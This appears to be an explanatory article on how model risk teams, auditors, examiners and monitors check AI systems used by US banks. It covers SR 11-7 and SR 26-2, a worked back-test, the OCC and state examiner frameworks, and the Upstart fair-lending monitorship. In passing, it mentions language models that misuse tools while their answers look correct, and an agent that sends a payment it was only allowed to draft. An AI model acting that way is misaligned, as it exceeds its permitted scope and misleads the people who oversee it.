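# Independent evaluation of AI systems in finance: what model risk teams and auditors can verify

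## Who checks an AI system in a financial firm, and what they can see

Independent evaluation of AI in finance means having people other than the builders check a system that a bank, lender or insurer relies on. Banks have long used statistical models to approve loans, value securities and work out how much capital to hold. Many newer models are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the model to past data and nobody writes down the rules it ends up applying. Financial firms also use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) mention their use for summarising documents, answering customers' questions and extracting information for lending in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*.

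All of these systems carry model risk, the chance of harm or loss when people base decisions on a model that is wrong or misused. An evaluation layer, made up of people, tests and records separate from the builders, stands between the model and those who rely on it. Two reviewers in that layer can both report that they "checked the model" but mean different things, because they saw different evidence and answered different questions.

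A bank might use a model to help decide who gets a personal loan. The model estimates each applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history, and the bank turns down anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off. The bank's own data scientists build the model, and its loan officers use it.

### From the developer to the supervisor

The model's developers test it first. They score past loans that they kept out of the training data, compare the scores with what the borrowers did, and feed in extreme values to see where the model breaks down. The bank pays them, and their managers usually want the model in service. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes the developer as an important source of information, but not one to rely on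 alone. Loan officers and their managers also challenge the model's results, but the guidance notes that users are less likely to question a result that works in their favour. A developer can delay a launch, but the business decides whether to use the model.

The validation team consists of experts who check whether a model works as intended for its use, and where it fails. They are also bank employees, usually in the risk department and answering to the chief risk officer. Of all the checkers inside the bank, they come closest to being able to stop a model's use. Under the 2011 guidance, which the agencies replaced in April 2026, risk-control staff were expected to have the authority to restrict a model's use. The bank was expected to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of service, or run it under very tight limits, until it resolved them, and to reject a model that was beyond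 repair.

The standard for this work is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. An expert validator whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks independence, and a junior analyst who finds a flaw may lack the standing to get it fixed. As a practical sign of influence, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use, because of validation. An outsider can look for such a record. Validators can now hand some of the work to AI agents that read submissions, run tools and draft findings. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) argues that an agent must never gain the power to waive tests or approve models.

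Banks commonly describe these jobs as "three lines", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets out for organisations of every kind. The first line is the people who run the business and own its risks, here the lending department and the developers. The second is the specialists who monitor and challenge them, such as validators, and the third is internal audit. In the 2020 version, the institute stated that staff in second-line roles, such as validators, belong to management and are "never fully independent" from it, whatever their reporting lines. The institute revised the text in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure survived. However, a critic whose case appears in the GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* complains that the new definition makes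 it harder to say where functions such as information security belong.

Internal audit checks whether a firm's staff carry out its controls, including validation, and whether those controls work. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and receives the reports. To protect their independence, internal auditors make no management decisions. They can tell the board that the bank is using the loan model without a finished validation, but they cannot switch the model off. They check whether the bank's inventory of models is complete, whether validations happened on time, and whether the validators had an incentive to report bad news, but they do not repeat the validators' work. Outsiders rarely learn the results, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives as one reason for not regarding internal audits of AI as credible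 and independent.

A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a system or reviews evidence about it and reports its findings. Usually the bank or the model's supplier chooses the evaluator, pays it and receives the report, and the contract settles what it may examine and who else may read the result. The evaluator has no power to stop the model from being used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading AI developers are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers, need the developers' goodwill to get access to future models, and may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. An evaluator hoping for a second contract from a bank is in much the same position.

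The financial-statement auditor is easily confused with these other reviewers, but gives an opinion on the company's accounts. At a company listed in the United States, a board committee appoints the auditor and sets the fee, the company pays it, and the opinion goes to the shareholders and the board. The loan model is relevant to the audit only where its output affects the accounts, for example in the estimate of future loan losses, so the auditor may never look at a model that only sorts applicants. The auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion but cannot take a model out of use, and a clean opinion is not evidence that the lending is fair.

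Only the supervisor can examine a bank's AI system without being invited. The law determines which agency examines the bank, though the industry may still fund that agency. The OCC, for example, is funded mainly by fees from the banks it supervises. Examiners report to their agency and to the bank, and keep most of their findings confidential. They do not normally approve a lending model in advance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wrote in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* that they would not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance. They could still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices, including by ordering a bank to stop.

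### Before launch, at intervals, on every output

Testing by developers and validation mostly happen before a model goes live. The Federal Reserve and other agencies allow earlier use in some cases, such as an urgent business need, and suggest monitoring the model more closely or limiting its use in the meantime.

After launch, reviewers check AI systems periodically. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, and internal auditors and examiners follow their own schedules. Yearly reviews are poorly suited to a system that can change overnight. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) therefore lists events that should trigger a new validation, including a new version from the supplier, a changed prompt, and a drafting tool beginning to inform decisions.

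The same article gives an example of what a periodic check on a language model might report. Over twenty runs on a fixed set of cases, the output has an average faithfulness score of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The average passes the threshold of 0.85, but if the scores follow a bell curve, more than a fifth of runs would fall below it, so the example also sends failures to human review.

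Some people and software rules check each output as the system produces it. For example, a loan officer may compare an AI-written summary with the file before using it, or a software rule may block a forbidden answer. These checks can catch a bad output before anyone acts on it, but they cannot show that a model turns down one group more often than another, because that pattern appears only across many decisions.

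### What a checker can see

Query access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. A tester with query access can submit an invented applicant twice, changing just the income, and compare the scores, but any set of queries covers a small fraction of the possible inputs. Decision records are the bank's logs of real cases, including the inputs, the score, whether a loan officer overrode it, and what the borrower later did. For a language model, they may also include the prompts, the documents it retrieved and the actions it took in other software. Payzun and colleagues stress the value of such records in finance because a system can violate a policy or misuse a tool and still produce an answer that looks correct.

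Inside access means being able to examine the model's code, parameters (the numbers learned in training), training data or development records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides this into "white-box" access to the model itself and "outside-the-box" access to information about how it was developed and deployed, including the code, documentation, data and developers' own test results. Someone with the loan model's parameters can recompute any score, but only the development records would show that the team had tried a version with a smaller gap between groups and dropped it.

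*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the usual pattern of access: a model's owner sees its internals, a firm that deploys someone else's model has the logs, and a regulator who arrives after an incident starts with inputs and outputs. One bank can hold two of these positions at once, with inside access to the loan model it built and only logs for the chatbot it gets from a vendor, so a job title doesn't determine what someone can see. "White-box" includes training data in *AI Forensics* but excludes it in Casper and colleagues' scheme, so readers can't tell from the label alone what the tester examined. Even people with the deepest access miss things, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

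People call such systems opaque, which can refer to three separate problems. *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges* (Manoles, 2026) describes all three in banks that build on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A supplier may keep a model's data or parameters secret. Better contract terms can solve this. Without them, the 2011 guidance called for banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs slightly and watching the output, and on comparison with other models.

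A model can also be too complex to read. A reviewer with full access to a network's billions of parameters still can't tell from them why the bank refused an applicant, and no contract can solve this problem.

A supplier can change its model without notice, so that the validation report on file describes a model no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues mention providers that swap in weaker or compressed versions when their systems are overloaded. Payzun and colleagues want banks to treat any change of model as a controlled change and to rerun accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios, but banks can do this only if someone notices the change.

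### Four claims, and two ways of checking them

An evaluator also has to know which claim to check. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say a robustness claim should name the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the pass mark. A claim such as "the loan model is sound" leaves out almost all of this. In finance the claim is usually one of four: that the system predicts well, that it is fair, that its explanations or summaries are faithful, or that the controls around it operate.

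Prediction is the easiest to check, once enough time has passed. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 5 percent chance of default, about five in a hundred of them should have defaulted. The evidence is still incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted.

Owotogbe and colleagues define a fair system as one that avoids unjustified differences in outcomes for people or groups based on their characteristics. A gap in approval rates between men and women can be measured, but whether it is justified depends on the law, on what the lender legitimately needs, and on whether another model would meet those needs with a smaller gap. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass a simple statistical test and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

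Faithfulness has two meanings that writers on AI often confuse. Explanation faithfulness is whether the reasons given for an output are the ones that produced it. Suppose a bank's refusal letter cites high debt, but the score would have been the same with half the debt, and a short credit history pushed the applicant over the cut-off. The letter is plausible but unfaithful. Source faithfulness is whether a generated text says only what its source documents support. If a company's report shows revenue falling 4 percent and the AI summary has it rising 4 percent, the summary is unfaithful. A summary that repeats an error in the report is faithful but wrong. A reader can check source faithfulness by comparing the summary with the report. Checking explanation faithfulness requires evidence about how the model arrived at its score, because there is no source document to compare the letter with.

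The claim that controls operate is about people and procedures. An auditor might pull fifty loan files and look for the human review that bank policy requires. Finding all fifty reviews shows that the control ran, but not that the reviewers were right.

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish testing a system, which produces observations of its behaviour under particular conditions, from auditing, which means judging whether the evidence as a whole is adequate for the claim. A tester might run ten thousand past applications through the loan model and measure the results. Someone auditing the process would ask whether that test used the version now in service, whether it took place before launch, and what the bank did about a bad result. Either check can go well while the other fails. A bank can have every form signed but use a badly chosen fairness measure, or it can run an excellent test on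 a model it never deployed. An opaque model can still pass a process audit, because auditability, as Verma and colleagues use the word, depends on documentation, logs and traceable data, which a system can have without being explainable.

Assurance is an independent party's conclusion, stated with a given level of confidence, that a claim meets set criteria. Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value. The top two levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception by the company, and they were not yet feasible in January 2026.

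## US bank guidance on model risk, from 2011 to 2026

The guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 was the main US text on checking banks' models for fifteen years. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. Under it, validators were expected to show that a model's design suited its purpose (conceptual soundness), that the model kept working in use (ongoing monitoring), and that its outputs matched what later happened (outcomes analysis).

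On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validators still have the same three jobs, but the new guidance covers fewer systems and gives banks more say over how closely to examine each one. The law firm Davis Polk notes that many people had found the old text too prescriptive, yet unclear in key areas.

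### Which models the guidance covers

Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that divides debts by income, and fixed rules not based on such theories. A machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default is clearly covered, but a rule that rejects every applicant with a recent bankruptcy may not be, even if it rejects more people than the model does. A validation report on the model alone can therefore miss much of how the bank makes lending decisions.

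Banks then rank their models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business depends on the model's output, measured, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is used for, and models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements generally rank higher. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

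This ranking is based on the bank's own exposure. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses a model to lend $300 each to 100,000 people. The loans total $30 million, less than a thousandth of the bank's assets, so the bank could reasonably call the model immaterial despite the number of borrowers it affects. The agencies define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and SR 26-2 contains no fairness test, so a validator could do everything in the guidance without comparing approval rates between groups. Lenders' duty not to discriminate comes from other law, chiefly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

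### Conceptual soundness: is the design sensible?

A validator can read the formula of a traditional credit model. If the model adds points for each year in the same job, the validator can ask whether the number of points is plausible and whether the pattern would hold in a recession. A validator cannot usefully read a model built from thousands of decision trees this way. In SR 26-2, the agencies suggest that for such models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of the theory. They also expect a critical look at the developers' evidence, including their data choices, assumptions and tests.

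For comparison, the validator might fit a simple model to the same data and score the same 2,000 applicants with both models. If the models disagree about 100 applicants, the validator can pull those files and look for the reason. The complex model may have learned that a high card balance matters less for people who pay it off every month, or it may have picked up a data error. Agreement on the other 1,900 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models learned from the same records, including any mistakes in them.

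Interpretability measures estimate how much each input contributed to a score. They can expose an input that should not matter, such as the order in which applications arrived. But they are approximations, so a validator who relies on them is assuming that they describe the model's calculation accurately.

Google's *Applying Existing AI/ML Model Risk Management Guidance* argues that regulators should rely mainly on extensive testing of outcomes, and that explanations may not be enough to establish that a model as a whole is sound. Google sells AI services to banks and would benefit from this approach, but the argument has merit because a good explanation of one refusal gives a validator very little evidence about the accuracy of 2,000 predictions.

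Outcome tests cover only conditions that have already occurred. A model trained in years of low unemployment might learn that a recent job change is harmless, and it would keep passing these tests until unemployment rose. A review of the model's design could catch the problem in advance, but an opaque model makes such a review difficult.

### Outcomes analysis: a worked back-test

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with real results. Back-testing, one form of it, suits opaque models well because the validator needs only the predictions and what happened afterwards. For a credit model, though, the validator must wait for borrowers to repay or default, and has no repayment results for applicants the bank refused.

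Suppose a bank makes 2,000 loans, each with a predicted 3 percent chance of default within a year. It expects 60 defaults and gets 75. The model may be too optimistic, or the bank may have been unlucky.

If loans default independently of one another, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6. The 15 extra defaults therefore put the total about 2.0 standard deviations above the expected number (a z-score of about 2.0). If the model is accurate, 75 or more defaults would occur roughly 3 percent of the time. This result justifies a closer look, but a bank that ran the test on 100 accurate models would get about three such results by chance.

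The calculation depends heavily on the loans being independent, and they usually aren't. A factory closure can push many borrowers in one town into default together, and a recession can do the same across the country. The total number of defaults then varies much more from year to year, even when the 3 percent estimate is right on average.

If every pair of loans has the same default correlation ρ, the variance of the number of defaults grows by a factor of 1 + (2,000 − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation to about 13 and cuts the z-score to 1.1. At 0.01, the standard deviation is about 35 and the z-score is 0.4, so 75 defaults would be unremarkable. The 2,000 loans then give about as much information on the default rate as 95 independent ones.

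A pass becomes less convincing for the same reason. In a good year, the loans could still produce 60 defaults even if the model badly underestimates risk. Adding another 2,000 loans from that year would help less than adding loans from a year with different economic conditions.

The total can also hide errors that cancel out. For example, half of the 2,000 borrowers might have a predicted default rate of 2 percent and the other half 4 percent, which again makes 60 expected defaults. If 35 people default in the first group and 25 in the second, the total is right, but the model has ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Validators therefore break the results down by score, product and region, and check whether borrowers with higher predicted risk default more often.

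SR 26-2 leaves the performance thresholds to each bank. If a model shows material errors or repeatedly misses its threshold, the agencies suggest that the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. An auditor should check when the bank set the threshold, because a team that has already seen a z-score of 2.0 can easily choose a limit of 2.5 so that the model passes.

### Monitoring, and models from vendors

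Ongoing monitoring begins after a model is approved. The bank looks for changes in its products, customers, data or markets that could stop the model from working as expected. It can do most of this with an opaque model. If the share of applicants above the cut-off jumps from 20 to 28 percent in a month, the validator can check whether the applicants' incomes changed, whether a data supplier began reporting debts differently, or whether someone installed a new version of the model. The bank can therefore detect a change long before it has data on defaults, but the change may be harmless.

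SR 11-7 told banks to expect developmental evidence and test results from the vendors of models they bought, and to keep enough knowledge in-house to cope if a contract ended. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations in SR 26-2 as streamlined. In it, the agencies accept that vendors may withhold some components, but still call it sound practice for banks to understand a vendor model's design and development data. They don't explain how a bank should do this when the vendor withholds that information.

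Such a bank can test the model on its own customers, compare it with a simpler model and monitor its results. These checks may give good evidence of the model's accuracy, but very little evidence about whether its design is sound. The agencies allow internal or external parties to do the validation, apparently including a firm hired by the vendor.

In September 2026 the agencies also proposed to replace their broader 2023 guidance on third-party risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies want to move away from process-driven approaches, but banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf in regulated activities. Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December.

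### Independence, and the role of internal audit

Under SR 11-7, validators were generally supposed to be people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work critically and did further checks. Separate reporting lines could support independence, but banks should judge it by actions and outcomes.

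SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, including the requirement that reviewers be independent enough to stay objective. It also mentions the conflicts that can arise when developers and validators have different incentives. But it drops the general statement that validators should not be involved in developing or using the model. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure. SR 26-2 also omits the 2011 passages on risk staff's authority to restrict a model and on rejecting a model that is beyond repair.

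In practice, the difference may be small at a bank that already has a strong validation team. But at a bank that wants to save money, the head of lending could have two of the model's developers validate each other's work. An auditor could cite a sentence in SR 11-7 that this arrangement contradicted, whereas under SR 26-2 the auditor has to argue that the two developers weren't objective, which is much harder to prove from the files.

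The 2011 guidance gave internal auditors a standing part in the framework. They keep their role, but the agencies now introduce it with the phrase "in cases where internal audit is part of" the bank's practices. Unless someone on the audit team understands correlated defaults, an auditor may confirm that a back-test ran on time and still accept a z-score that means very little.

### What happens if a bank ignores the guidance

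The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may find it relevant if their models are unusually widespread or complex, or if they do business beyond traditional community banking. The guidance is unenforceable regardless of a bank's size.

Supervisors can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound" practices, but the OCC and the FDIC have redefined the latter. *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices*, by the law firm Crowell, describes the new rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026 and changes what examiners at the two agencies must show before they bring an enforcement action. Crowell stresses that banks still face the same standards of prudent risk management and that examiners keep their discretion over ratings.

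According to Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision* (2026), an examiner who finds a weakness too minor for a formal "matter requiring attention" may make a supervisory observation instead. The bank does not have to fix the problem or tell its board, and the examiner may not formally track whether it makes changes. So if an examiner considers a late back-test minor, the bank's own staff may be the only people who follow up.

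### Why the agencies left out generative and agentic AI

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in a footnote, which calls them novel and rapidly evolving. Generative AI produces text and other content, as in a chatbot or a tool that summarises loan files, and agentic AI takes actions such as sending a payment. Other AI models, such as machine-learning credit scores, stay in scope. The bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

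The three parts of validation fit such systems badly. A summary is not a quantitative estimate, and no later event shows whether it was right, as a default does for a credit score. The same request can also produce different answers on different days.

A language model outside the guidance can still supply inputs to a model the guidance covers. For example, it might read an applicant's bank statements and pass the monthly income to a credit model. Validating the credit model includes checking the quality of its inputs, so a careful validator would have to test the extracted incomes.

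The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing a framework that did not fit but sees a risk in not replacing it. Its author expects examiners to keep asking banks how they monitor, test and challenge these systems. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though it was labeled guidance. The GAO was deciding whether the agencies should have submitted the text to Congress, but its conclusion helps explain why banks treated the guidance as an obligation.

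Others emphasize the duties that remain. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to address the risks, and Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks that examiners already have some usable tools. Both may be right, but two validators could now set quite different tests for the same chatbot without departing from the model risk guidance.

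Davis Polk expected the agencies to set out principles for these systems in future guidance. The agencies had also promised a request for information, a public call for evidence on banks' use of AI. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether they have issued it.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a supervisory framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), in Bulletin 2026-54. "Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general, not just for machines more intelligent than people. Citing Executive Order 14434, the OCC uses the term for the technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence, and its definition also includes their "promise" and "potential".

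Because SR 26-2 already covers other AI models, the OCC's framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems. It creates no requirements for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Compliance departments will probably do so anyway, since it shows what examiners may ask. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

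The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six "pillars". The examples of evidence below draw on these components and on Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Evidence a bank might have |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | A list of permitted and forbidden uses, users and data |
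| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit | A rating based on consequences, reversibility and autonomy |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Approval steps, access limits and data checks |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named owner, an inventory and alert thresholds |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers | Tested plans for suspending the system and working without it |
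| Assurance | Whether the controls keep working | Test results, records, vendor reviews and audit findings |

The OCC suggests that a bank may rate risk by the consequences of failure, how much the bank delegates to the system and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, such fixed rules may not count as a model.

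The assurance pillar includes testing, vendor risk, documentation and independent challenge. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. In a related component on performance monitoring, the OCC suggests that banks look at rare but harmful failures as well as average performance. For example, a tool that summarises 10,000 loan files and is faithful in 99.5 percent of them still gets 50 wrong, and the average does not show whether those errors concern spelling or income.

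A bank may document an agent's job before launch and after any material change. Morrison Foerster lists what the record could contain, including what the agent is not designed to do, who may use it, which systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. An auditor can compare that record with the logs. If the record limits the agent to drafting payments and the logs show that it sent one, the auditor has found a control failure without knowing the model's parameters.

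Banks can interpret the framework's position on vendors and independent challenge in two ways. The OCC tells examiners that uses with serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. But according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the model risk component, banks may also adapt how independent their checks are to how quickly a system changes and how much it relies on vendors. A bank could take this as a reason to have an outsider test a vendor's fast-changing chatbot, or it could decide that an independent review would be out of date within weeks and leave the checking to the team that runs the chatbot.

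Most of the suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do, and the summary of the testing component gives no pass mark. Examiners using the framework could find plenty of evidence about controls without establishing how often a bank's AI summaries match their sources.

### The state examiners' playbook

The OCC supervises only national banks, federal savings associations and some foreign banks' US offices. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook with questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and a set of risk tiers. The playbook covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

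PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes how, by mid-November, states were bringing AI into routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks and other financial firms document their use of it. Most US banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so for many, a state examiner's list may be the most direct official statement of which documents to keep. Like the OCC's framework, such a list mainly helps examiners check controls.

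### Does flexibility strengthen or weaken the check?

Supporters of the new approach can argue that it gives validators more time for material models. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and 40 validators, and each review takes one person two weeks. Reviewing every model annually would take 2,000 working weeks, slightly more than the team has in a year. If 200 of the models are material, the team could spend six weeks on each of those and still have time to review the rest briefly. Six weeks would be enough to rebuild a comparison model or investigate correlated defaults.

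The OCC had already accepted part of this argument for small banks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the agency told examiners not to criticise a community bank just for how often it validates its models, if the schedule suits the bank's risks.

The argument against these changes is that several checks are weakening at once. Banks decide which models are material and have more freedom over who validates them, and a poor decision on either point is no longer enough for examiners to criticize a bank. Examiners may also see less. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the head of the OCC is capping the days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee. Internal auditors, who are the bank's own employees, then have to catch more of the weak validations.

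The argument about validators' time is persuasive as long as banks classify their models honestly, and SR 26-2 puts little outside pressure on them to do so. An internal auditor could test the classifications by sampling the models the bank calls immaterial and checking how many customers each one affects, what has changed since the bank classified it, and who made the decision. If the lending department made most of those decisions, the bank has saved validation time by giving up independence.

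## The Upstart monitorship: testing a working credit model for fairness

The US guidance on model risk contains no fairness test. One of the few public examples of such a test on a working credit model comes from a private agreement. Upstart uses machine learning to decide who gets a personal loan from its partner banks and at what interest rate. Between 2020 and 2024, the law firm Relman Colfax tested Upstart's model for discrimination, using the company's own data. It described the work in four public reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, published in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

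### A dispute about colleges

Upstart's model considers applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, published quotes it had requested on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan. It changed the applicant's college between requests but kept details such as job and income the same. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

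Upstart replied that its model and the tester's credit report had both changed during the two and a half months of requests, and that these changes explained about half of the differences. The SBPC disputed this, and Relman Colfax took no side. The SBPC had only query access, so it could not keep the model fixed while varying the college.

At the time, Upstart sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their students' average admission-test scores. More than 95 percent of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. Before the monitorship began, Upstart switched to graduates' average incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so its results don't show how much these changes helped.

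### Who appointed the monitor, and what it could see

Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the SBPC, Upstart hired Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor and paid its costs, up to $1.75 million. The fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the firm without good cause. The SBPC and the Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, promised not to sue Upstart over its platform's compliance with fair lending law while the agreement lasted. In return, Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. If it refused, the two groups could end the agreement and regain their freedom to sue, but they could not ask a court to enforce the promise.

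Upstart had to supply the data and documents the tests required, but it could withhold source code and algorithm details beyond what Relman Colfax judged reasonably necessary. Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin. Their team searched for fairer models on a copy of Upstart's model, which they called a facsimile, and planned to retrain promising candidates inside Upstart's own systems to confirm the results. The team had far more than query access, but its access had gaps. For example, when it tested for proxies for race, it saw many variables under generic names.

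All three parties could comment on drafts, and Relman Colfax had the final say. But the firm could not publish "the specific results of how Upstart performed" on any test. The public reports therefore give thresholds and the direction of most findings, but no approval rates by race.

Relman Colfax did not examine Upstart's marketing or loan servicing. It also left out applicants whom every partner bank's rules would have excluded, for example because of a low credit score or a recent bankruptcy. A comparison for the first quarter of 2021 suggested that these rules did not change the mix of applicants much. The firm gave no opinion on whether Upstart had complied with the law.

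### Estimating race from a name and an address

Outside mortgages, US lenders usually don't know their applicants' race. Upstart supplied the estimates that it already used for its own fairness tests. They came from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. The standard calculation is:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

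Suppose 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40 percent are white, and a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white, so the applicant has a 1.2 / 1.6 = 75 percent chance of being Black. Relman Colfax would have counted this person as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one.

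BISG weighting can hide an approval gap between applicants who have the same estimated odds of being Black or white. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 75 percent chance of being Black and a 25 percent chance of being white, and the lender approves 45 of the 75 who are Black (60 percent) and 20 of the 25 who are white (80 percent). The weights count each of the 65 approvals as 75 percent Black and 25 percent white, so both groups appear to have an approval rate of 65 percent. BISG can reveal a gap only through differences between people with different surnames or addresses.

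The estimates were too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants, so the team did not test for disparities affecting them. The team determined age from dates of birth and estimated sex from first names.

### Does any input stand in for race?

A lender that uses race as an input commits disparate treatment, which means illegally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The ban also covers close proxies, which are inputs that are predictive solely or largely because they correlate with such a characteristic. Language preference is a common example because it is closely tied to national origin.

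To look for proxies, the team trained simpler "surrogate" models to guess each borrower's group from Upstart's inputs, and compared their guesses with random ones based on the size of each group. It scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of positive guesses that are right with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1.

| What the surrogate had to guess | Random guesses | Logistic regression | Random forest |
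|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Whether aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter, though a stricter reviewer might have looked further into the rise of almost 0.1 for sex. The team also ranked the inputs by how much each one revealed about a borrower's group. Every input scored below 0.1 for race and below 0.3 for sex, on a scale where 0.3 is a common warning level.

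Age was different because many credit variables measure time. The team retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the inputs that best predicted age. If those inputs were useful only for telling old from young, removing them should have made no difference within either group. Relman Colfax found a small but statistically significant effect in at least one of the groups, and concluded that the inputs were probably not solely proxies for age. Upstart added evidence from SHAP, a common interpretability measure.

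The firm still recommended limiting how far back some of the model's inputs could go, such as the year of an applicant's latest degree. For example, a lender might treat every credit account older than ten years as ten years old, so that the model cannot use very old accounts to identify older applicants.

These tests can miss proxies for race that a machine-learning model creates by combining inputs. Suppose half of Black applicants and half of white applicants have a store card, and half of each group rent their homes. Neither fact alone helps predict an applicant's race. But if Black applicants usually have both traits or neither, while white applicants usually have just one, the two facts together are a strong clue. A random forest can find some combinations like this, but the team trained it to predict race, so it doesn't show which combinations Upstart's model forms when predicting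 default. Relman Colfax therefore wrote that it could not rule out proxies, and suggested that Upstart keep weighing the case for a more interpretable model.

### Measuring the gaps

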